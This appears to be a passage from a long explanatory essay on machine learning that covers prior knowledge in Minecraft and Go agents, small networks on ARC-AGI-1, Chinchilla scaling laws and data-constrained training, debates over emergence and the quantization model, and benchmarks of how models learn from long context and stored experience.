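For *Video PreTraining* (VPT, 2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. From these recordings, a network learned to infer a player's actions from video, and the researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of video from the internet. A second network learned to imitate the labeled actions. After reinforcement learning, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which can take a skilled person more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The same reinforcement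 learning made almost no progress when it started from random weights.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues showed in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that a system could learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without human play to imitate. Their system, DreamerV3, learns to predict what will happen in the game and then practises mainly on its own predictions. In effect, it learns the kind of simulator that AlphaZero was given.

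| System | What it learned from people | Its own experience | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million expert moves | Many games against itself | Several months |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 4.9 million games | 3 days |
| AlphaZero (chess) | None | 44 million games | 9 hours on 5,064 specialised chips |
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of video | Further reinforcement learning | 9 days on 720 graphics processors, for the video stage |
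| DreamerV3 | None | Up to 100 million actions, or about 1,400 hours | One graphics processor |

DreamerV3 had an easier task than VPT, so its apparently far greater efficiency should be read with caution. It needed to find a diamond, while VPT had to make a diamond pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks quicker to break and gave DreamerV3 simple commands for making tools, whereas VPT had to move a mouse around the screen as a person does. A fairer comparison is within the VPT experiments, where the learner and the task were the same and only the video training differed. The learner succeeded when trained on video of human play and failed without it.

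In Minecraft, DreamerV3 received a reward at each of 12 milestones, such as the first log, the first wooden pickaxe and the first piece of iron, with the early milestones leading to the later ones. Someone who knew how to play had to choose them, so the system had a human's list of what to learn even though it had no human examples.

### The "bitter lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from cases such as AlphaGo Zero that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods overtook theirs as computers got cheaper. Similarly, the network that imitated Go experts led at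 first but was overtaken within a day.

Critics reply that these general methods contain a good deal of human knowledge. Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaZero did not have to learn how to search through possible moves, because its designers had built that in. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that engineers design image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears. The game study by Dubey and colleagues used a network of this kind.

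The people who built the Go and chess programs listed the prior knowledge they had supplied. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules, a network laid out like the board, and the knowledge that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. Rotations and reflections turned each position into eight. The network's design also suited Go, where a stone's safety depends on the points next to it. This design may also have affected the order in which the program learned. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

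AlphaZero shows that some of this prior knowledge was unnecessary. It did not use rotations and reflections, which don't preserve the rules of chess, and it still learned Go. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped description of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same. They kept the rules, however, and every search depended on them.

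Sutton would accept much of this. In his essay, he allows for image networks that treat all parts of a picture alike, and he wants researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than the discoveries themselves. So the two sides agree that a learner needs some bias but disagree about how specific it should be. AlphaZero supports Sutton, because nearly the same settings worked for three games. But his lesson is about which methods work best as computation gets cheaper, and more computation allows more trials only if trials are easy to run. A doctor testing a drug has no set of rules from which to compute whether it works.

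### Small networks on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to test how well a learner copes with little experience. The solver has no simulator to practise on. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three to five, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might complete a pattern or remove everything except the largest shape. The solver gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. There are 400 puzzles for training and another 400 for public evaluation.

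Very small networks now do surprisingly well on the public evaluation puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% with a network that improves its answer by passing it repeatedly through the same few layers. The programmer mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a more conventional network that trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, reports the highest of these scores. Its network has 75 million weights and took a little over four hours to train and test on one processor.

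All of them started from random weights and read no text. This makes them look like cases of fast learning from almost nothing, but they got prior knowledge in other ways. mvakde removed parts of his system to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 44% |
| Each cell's place given as one number instead of three coordinates | 24% |
| No separate set of adjustable numbers for each puzzle | 24% |
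| Each puzzle trained on its own | 20% |

With the coordinates, the network does not have to discover that a grid has rows and columns, and that knowledge alone adds 20 percentage points. The network uses a separate set of numbers for each puzzle to store what is particular to that puzzle's rule. To learn these numbers, it must first train on the evaluation puzzles' own example pairs, though it never sees the answers. Cognizant also trained its system on these pairs. The system includes a check, devised by a programmer, that discards answers that break a relation common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the two grids.

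Most of these systems also practise on altered copies of the puzzles, with different colours or with the grids rotated or reflected. The copies teach the systems that a rule usually doesn't depend on a particular colour or direction. They also greatly increase the number of training examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, found that one well-known recursive model would train on more than 300,000 altered or repeated examples to learn a single puzzle with three pairs.

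The training puzzles also supply prior knowledge. mvakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a network can learn the skills beforehand and only has to combine them in a new way. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured how much this helps by training two kinds of network with and without the 400 training puzzles. In both conditions, the networks then practised on each evaluation puzzle separately. The recursive model's best score rose from 19.6% to 37.5% with the training puzzles. The other network, designed like an image-recognition system, gained much less, from 35.5% to 40.0%, perhaps because its design already supplied some of what the recursive model had to learn. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

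In the same experiment, twenty times as much practice on each puzzle's own pairs, with no new examples, improved the score in every comparison, typically by about 6 points. Without the training puzzles, the gains were larger, between 8 and 19 points. The extra practice therefore replaced some of the missing knowledge, but it took more than ten times the computing time.

A little knowledge of the right kind may help a learner more than a lot of the wrong kind. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, scored about 2% after simple further training on a small set of puzzles. The model was trained on far more text than any person has read, but it received the grids as text and got only one attempt at each puzzle. Newer language models with more suitable training do much better.

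The small networks' knowledge also seems to be specific. Cognizant reports a score of about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format, compared with 76% on the first collection.

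## Scaling: does a larger model gain new abilities?

The best of the small ARC networks has 75 million weights. Chatbot companies have built much larger models, and much of their progress has come from scaling, which means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Larger models can do things that smaller ones can't. They have usually also been trained on more data, so this difference isn't clear evidence for the common view that raw computing power produces new abilities.

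If N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens, then training a language model takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. A developer with more computation can spend it on a larger model, on more text, or on both. To find the best split, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that whenever developers double the size of a model, they should also double the amount of text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens for each of them.

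If training text grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text and uses a hundred times as much computation. Any new ability it gains may come from the extra text, whereas a faster chip alone would only have produced the smaller model sooner.

### What more parameters can't do

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L, which is the average penalty, −log p, that a model incurs on each new token:

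$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because no predictor can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. In an infinitely large model the second term disappears, which leaves a minimum loss of $E + B/D^{\beta}$.

The published constants for this floor are E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They give 2.93 for a billion training tokens and 1.87 for a trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 240 of the original results from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding had distorted the constants, and the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which put the floors at 2.88 and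 1.90. The correction matters more for deciding how much data to train on than for the floors. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

With the corrected constants, including A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
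|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.68 | 2.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.24 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 3.04 | 2.06 |
| No limit | 2.88 | 1.90 |

A loss of 2.88 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 18, and 1.90 means about 1 in 7. By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters trained on a trillion tokens has a lower loss than an infinitely large model trained on a billion tokens.

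Both columns are extrapolations, since the original models trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of computation. The formula also assumes that a given amount of extra text lowers the loss equally for models of every size. But in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes repeatedly on between 100 million and 400 million tokens, and found that larger models benefited more from extra text. This makes sense, because a small model can't absorb everything in the text it already has.

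More parameters help even when the data stays the same. The Pythia models, a published family, range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding the tables that represent tokens) and were all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same collection. Across the six smallest, each tenfold increase in size cut the loss by about 17%. The largest model's loss was higher than this trend would give. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian models with up to 6 billion parameters and also reports that larger models did better on the same data, but with rapidly diminishing gains.

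### Spending computation to save text

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that a model sees each token once, but a developer who has run out of text can repeat it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data. Beyond four passes, the benefit of more computation fell rapidly. With too many passes, the network overfits, meaning it memorises accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

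*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a better training method can get out of a fixed amount of text, here 200 million tokens, when computation is unlimited. With the usual method, the best model had a loss of 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first increased the weight decay, a form of regularisation in which the training program shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder to memorise accidents. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models did better again, and the loss closely followed

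$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so an infinitely large model would be barely better.

Kim and colleagues got better results with ensembles, in which they trained several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the limit for a single network of any size. This is probably because text contains many patterns that help with prediction, and networks tend to learn different subsets of them. If both the size and number of networks could grow without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17.

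| Method | Loss | Data the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, best result | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Nobody has reached the limits in the last two rows. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, had the same effect as using 3.75 times the data.

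Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every network has to process every question. Kim and colleagues also used a technique called distillation, in which eight networks with 300 million parameters generated text and a single new network of that size was trained on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text generated by one network helped train a better network of the same size. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, so the gain must have come from better use of the original 200 million tokens.

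A similar approach reduced the data needed for mathematics. Eight copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters, further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the saving came from better settings, though. On the same 4 billion tokens, one copy scored 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated data, compared with 30.6% with the original settings, which the 73-billion-token model also used.

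As in learning theory, computation can replace some of the data, but the gain appears to be a fixed factor. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the advantage stayed at about fivefold, and their fitted curves suggest that it would stay there with more tokens. They cite estimates that the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. By Hoffmann's rule, four times the computation requires twice as much text, so a fivefold reduction in the text needed would cover the shortfall for about two and a half years.

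Later work has improved on these methods without removing the limit. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked with 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations, and then got worse as they spent more. By adjusting the weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and adding ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same computation and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. In their formula, the share of the possible gain that an ensemble of M networks achieves is

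$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{\mu}$$

If μ is 1, as we would expect from a simple argument about averaging, two networks achieve half the possible gain and ten achieve 90%, so a thousand more could add at most the remaining 10%.

Other methods save smaller amounts. Xu and colleagues also trained their models to predict text with some of the earlier tokens hidden, and estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a network that reuses its computation from the previous token matched an ordinary one given 1.38 times as many tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that training on rephrased versions of documents lowered the limit for ensembles by at least another 0.12. How much of that counts as a saving depends on which model does the rephrasing, because a model trained on more text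 adds knowledge from outside the fixed supply.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A lower loss means better predictions on average, but people care more about whether a model can do a particular task. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). In their examples, models are given a few demonstrations of a task. Small models do no better than chance, and models above some size do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the abilities that people have called emergent. If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can predict from a small model what a large one will be able to do.

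Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the score is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
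| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost no progress until p passed 70%, and then a sudden new ability, even though the left-hand column shows steady progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a starker example, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with scale but applying a pass mark turns it into a jump from 0 to 1.

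Schaeffer's argument is a good reason to distrust many reported jumps and to measure small models with finer-grained scores, but the improvement is still real. For someone who needs the whole answer, a model that gets it right 60% of the time is far more useful than one that gets it right once in a thousand attempts.

Some thresholds remain even with a smoother score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a reply from Du and colleagues, who found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores. They suggest defining an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss, rather than in larger models.

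This definition puts less emphasis on size. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens would have the same loss as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If loss determined ability, the smaller model would have all the abilities of the larger one. But loss is only a rough guide to ability, because it averages over every kind of text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites several papers that found no direct correspondence between overall loss and performance on particular tasks.

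Some apparently new abilities may also be a single ability used in many tasks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the view that larger models are mostly better at in-context learning and benefit more from later training to follow instructions. Either change would raise scores on many tests at once, including tests of knowledge that the smaller model had but couldn't apply.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in small models too, and the staircase networks learned each new group of inputs in an abrupt step. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), researchers who split a language model's loss by type of example found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. The average can therefore look smooth even when it combines many sudden improvements, because they happen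 at different times.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

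They number the quanta from the most used to the least used and assume that the chance of needing quantum k in a random example is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{Z}$$

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and Z is a constant that makes them add up to 1. (This α plays a different part from the one in the loss formula.) Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones.

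Suppose that an example costs a loss of b if the network lacks the quantum it needs, and a smaller loss of a if the network has it. A network that has learned the first n quanta loses b only on examples that need a later one. Adding up the frequencies of those later quanta gives an average loss of about

$$L_n = a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha Z}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The model learns each quantum abruptly, but there are so many quanta that its average loss falls smoothly, as it does in real scaling experiments.

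Two things limit n. If each quantum takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/c of them. Michaud and colleagues also assume that the network can learn a quantum only if at least τ of its training examples need it. With D examples in total, about $Dp_k$ of them need quantum k, so the last one the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. The number of quanta learned is then the smaller of the two limits:

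$$n \approx \min\left\{\frac{N}{c},\; \left(\frac{D}{\tau Z}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}\right\}$$

If α = 0.4 and each quantum needs 100 examples, the network needs about 5 million examples to reach the thousandth quantum and about 120 million to reach the ten-thousandth. Learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but 25 times the data. With only 5 million examples, a larger or faster network still stops at about the thousandth quantum.

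If no training example needs a skill, then p is 0, and Dp is 0 for any D. The network never gets its 100 examples, so we would predict that adding parameters, computation or more of the same kind of text won't teach it the skill. A rare skill has the same problem in a finite collection. If only three examples need it, a thousand passes over the data still provide only three different examples. A model could also reach the lowest possible loss on its training distribution while lacking a skill that no example needs, since that skill would never have helped with a prediction.

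Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed the assumed pattern. In each task, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was even or odd. As they increased the amount of data or the size of the network, the network learned one task after another, roughly from most to least frequent, and its average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work on data that fits the theory's assumptions. In the Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They think that predicting most tokens depends on several quanta at once.

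The prediction about absent skills is much stronger when a component skill is missing from the training text than when only a combination of skills is missing. The theory treats quanta as independent, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out, so it doesn't cover how they combine. A model with 1,000 skills could combine them into nearly 500,000 pairs, many of which might never occur in its training text. If it can combine two skills that it learned separately, it can do some tasks that appear in none of its training examples. The same paper describes a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal in which a falling loss implies that a model gets better at combinations of skills as well as at single ones.

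Knowing one skill may also reduce the number of examples needed to learn the next. If so, τ varies between quanta, and the order of learning depends on more than frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network starts to learn some skills only after it has finished learning others. Unlike the original theory, all of these accounts leave a role for prior concepts, but none explains how a network could learn a component skill that is entirely absent from its data.

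### Is scale enough?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, and he pointed to teenagers, who learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. A few days later he added that scaling would keep producing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

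Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from data such as video. The quantization model gives this approach some support, because text contains few examples of things nobody bothers to write down. His byte comparison is weaker, because most of what reaches a child's eyes is repetitive.

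On the other side, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind wrote when the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025 that he saw "no walls in sight" for pre-training. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he had written down in 2017. It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few things, including computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He accepts that models need far more data than people do, but suggests that pre-training gives them part of what evolution gave us.

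Amodei counts broad experience as part of "scale", and Sutskever agrees that more of it would help. They disagree about whether a model trained this way will become able to learn new skills from as few examples as a person needs. A lower loss would not settle this, because it measures how well a model predicts text like its training text.

The successes of the leading models of 2026 don't settle the question either, because the companies that train them generally don't publish the number of parameters, the amount and type of data, or how they divided the computation between stages of training. If a new model solves problems that its predecessor couldn't, it might be larger, or its developers might have added more text about such problems. They might have used a method like that of Kim and colleagues, which lowers the loss as much as several times more data would. They might also have done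 more reinforcement learning, or let the model write for longer before it answers. Outsiders would see the same higher score in every case. Vinyals attributed Gemini 3's success to improvements in both pre-training and later training, but those improvements could have come from either better methods or more computation.

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of different sizes on the same data with equally well-tuned methods, as in the fixed-data experiments with smaller models. Training models of one size on different data could then show the effect of data. Companies probably make such comparisons on a small scale when they plan a large training run, but a run that costs many millions of dollars is hard to repeat just to find out why it worked.

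## Larger memory: learning from long documents and stored experience

After training, a model can still learn from the text in its context window. Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 in 2020 to a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, enough for several long novels. A model with a window that size can take in a whole manual at once, but may still be unable to generalise from the facts in it.

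Suppose a bank's computer predicts whether loan applicants will repay only by looking up past cases. It describes each applicant by ten features, such as age and income, and divides each feature into ten levels. This makes $10^{10}$ possible combinations, or cells. If all the cells are equally common, a million past cases fill at most one cell in 10,000, so the records will almost never contain a new applicant's exact combination. Filling 95% of the cells would take about 30 billion cases. If the bank knows that only two of the features matter, there are just 100 cells, and about 300 cases are enough to fill 95% of them.

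The computer could use the most similar past case instead, but then it needs a measure of similarity. Suppose it counts matching features, weighting all ten equally. The closest of a million cases will usually match a new applicant on seven or eight features, but there is only about a 50% chance that these include both of the features that matter.

Memory is much more useful to a learner that knows two features matter but not which two. There are only 45 pairs, and the learner can test each one on the cases it has stored. If repayment depends on nothing else, applicants who match on the right pair always have the same outcome, while those who match on a wrong pair often don't. A few hundred stored cases should be enough to find the right pair. A learner that had thrown the cases away would have to collect them again.

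### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so a language model is unlikely to have learned it in pre-training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn to translate it from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by comparing short runs of letters with those in a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

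The models of 2023 could fit only parts of the book in their context windows at a time. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all the materials in its context window, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The result became a well-known example of what a model can do with a large memory.

Seth Aycock and colleagues then asked which part of the book had helped. They separated its grammatical explanations from its example sentences with translations, and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. They found no evidence that the models could use the explanations effectively when translating. The results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

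A person who reads that the verb comes last can apply this rule to sentences unlike any in the book. The models were given the same explanations but seem to have translated mostly from the examples. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may use explanations better, so we need more recent tests.

### Rules that models read but don't apply

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 500 documents containing knowledge that was very unlikely to be in their training data. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language, and adapted the rest from existing material or took it from obscure or very recent sources. Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. The 1,899 tasks included judging a legal case and troubleshooting a product from its manual. Without the documents, a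 model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

With the documents, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. All ten models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Human checkers agreed with more than 90% of its grades in a sample of 100 answers, so the scores could still be off by several points.

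The models had plenty of memory for these tasks, since the average input was about 10,000 tokens and the longest was 65,000, well within their context windows. Longer reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. The models did best when they could apply rules that the document stated outright. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules. When a model had to work out a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment, the average score fell to 11.8%.

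Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping types. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failed answers, misapplied it in 62% and broke a formatting rule in 35%. The stronger models tended to ignore less material, but they misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones.

In one example, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to call a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro refused because the manual listed no such function. But its delivery plan left out the request for airspace permission that the manual required, and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it.

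These scores are low partly because a model must meet all of a task's criteria, about 17 of them, to solve it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve only about 1% of tasks, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

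Zhong and colleagues also found that the models often missed rules about what a valid answer must contain. For instance, a document might require a log to include an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model may identify the missing number but still leave out the phrase. Of the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single criterion, about three-quarters involved such a rule.

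This explains why better searching didn't help. The researchers tried twelve methods, including several that retrieve relevant passages or make the model check its work, and none beat supplying the whole document by more than a point. A search for passages about the question finds the facts that answer it, but about 77% of the rules could not be inferred from the question, even though nearly all of them were in the document.

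The researchers then had the model list the document's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%. Its lists covered about 94% of the rules in the marking criteria, so it could find almost every rule when told to look, yet it still failed most of the tasks. When the researchers used the same amount of computation for general self-criticism instead, the score fell back to its original level. When they gave the model lists made for other tasks, it did worse than with no list.

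Two related benchmarks use messier material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) has 405 tasks based on sources such as group chats and records of someone's everyday behaviour. The best of ten models solved 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. *CLBench-V* (2026) adds charts, maps and scanned pages, and distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. The best of six models scored only 0.28 overall. The model that was best at finding evidence and learning new knowledge was not the best at applying new information, so progress on one of these abilities may not bring progress on the others.

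### Going over stored text again

Zhong and colleagues made a model write down its conclusions. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a network that can process stored text further without writing anything.

When a language model processes a token, each layer stores two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value supplies the information passed to those later tokens. An ordinary model computes both from the token and the text before it, and never revises them.

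After every 256 tokens, the new model stops and runs the same stretch of text through its network one or three more times. Each time, it revises the stored keys and values, and a gate in the network controls how much of the old ones to keep. Lee and colleagues call this sleep. The weights don't change, and the stored keys and values take up no more space than before.

They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens of web text, then measured how well the models predicted code from projects that began in 2025, after the collection of the training text. A model that slept needed less than half as much of a project's code to predict the next part equally well:

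| Passes over each stretch | Earlier code needed for the same loss | Time to process a prompt | Extra time to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sleep) | About 16,000 tokens | 1× | None |
| 2 | About 7,600 tokens | About 2× | 2.6% |
| 4 | About 6,700 tokens | About 4× | 7.6% |

All three models held the same text in almost the same amount of memory, so the difference came from how they processed it. During sleep, a token can draw on later tokens in its stretch. When Lee and colleagues prevented this in a smaller model, its predictions got only slightly worse, so most of the benefit came from the extra processing.

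The models that slept gained their advantage after the first sleep, and it grew as they accumulated more text. They didn't start out knowing more. They predicted the first 256 tokens slightly worse than the ordinary model, and they scored about the same or slightly lower on short tests of knowledge and reasoning, which gave them no chance to sleep. In one test, the researchers labelled film reviews "foo" and "bar" instead of negative and positive, so a model had to learn from examples what the labels meant. The ordinary model improved less and less as it saw more examples, while the models that slept kept improving.

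As in the pre-training experiments by Kim and colleagues, computation replaced some of the data. But here too the returns diminished quickly. The second pass saved more than 8,000 tokens, and the next two together saved about 900 more.

Training also takes about two or four times as much computation, and Lee and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text rather than with equal computation. A larger ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation might close some of the gap, since larger models also learn faster from context. Nobody has yet tested sleep on a model close to the size of the leading chatbots.

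Lee and colleagues suggest that, with enough context and time, how steeply a model learns "may matter more than what it already knows". The code results support this if "what it already knows" means facts about the subject. But a procedure for learning is also a prior concept, and the model could revise its stored numbers usefully only because it had practised doing so on 32 billion tokens. The paper's generous estimate of how much language a person encounters in ten years is 1.4 billion tokens.

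### Notes from experience

A model can also store its own experience. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions as well as writing answers, can keep notes on its attempts at a task and read them before the next attempt. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several ways of doing this in unfamiliar environments. In Reflexion, the agent writes down what went wrong after each attempt. ReasoningBank draws general strategies from past attempts, and AWM stores routines that worked. OpenCode is a programming agent that can keep files and run its own code. These are the best scores with a strong model and a weaker one:

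| System | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 74.5 | 34.0 |
| EvoTest | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Reflexion | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| "Memory" | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 60.2 | 51.9 |
| "Naive" baseline | 53.4 | 48.7 |
| AWM | 50.7 | 47.0 |

Most of the systems helped Claude Opus 5 a lot and GPT-5 Mini little or not at all. OpenCode raised Claude Opus 5's score by 21 points and lowered GPT-5 Mini's by 15. The more capable model gained more from a better memory, as did the more capable learners among the people who listened to baseball commentary. However, OpenCode's results may be due as much to programming as to memory, because an agent that can write code can also use it to analyse the environment.

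Systems that processed more text did not always score higher. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest used 0.2 million tokens per episode and scored higher than the system labelled "memory", which used about 3.5 million.

Special memory systems don't always beat simply leaving past work in the context window. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests twelve systems on 301 tasks arranged in six sequences, where earlier tasks can help with later ones. Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.185 and cost about a quarter more to run. The gap is too small to say which is better, but the result doesn't justify the extra cost of Claude Code.

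### Context or weights?

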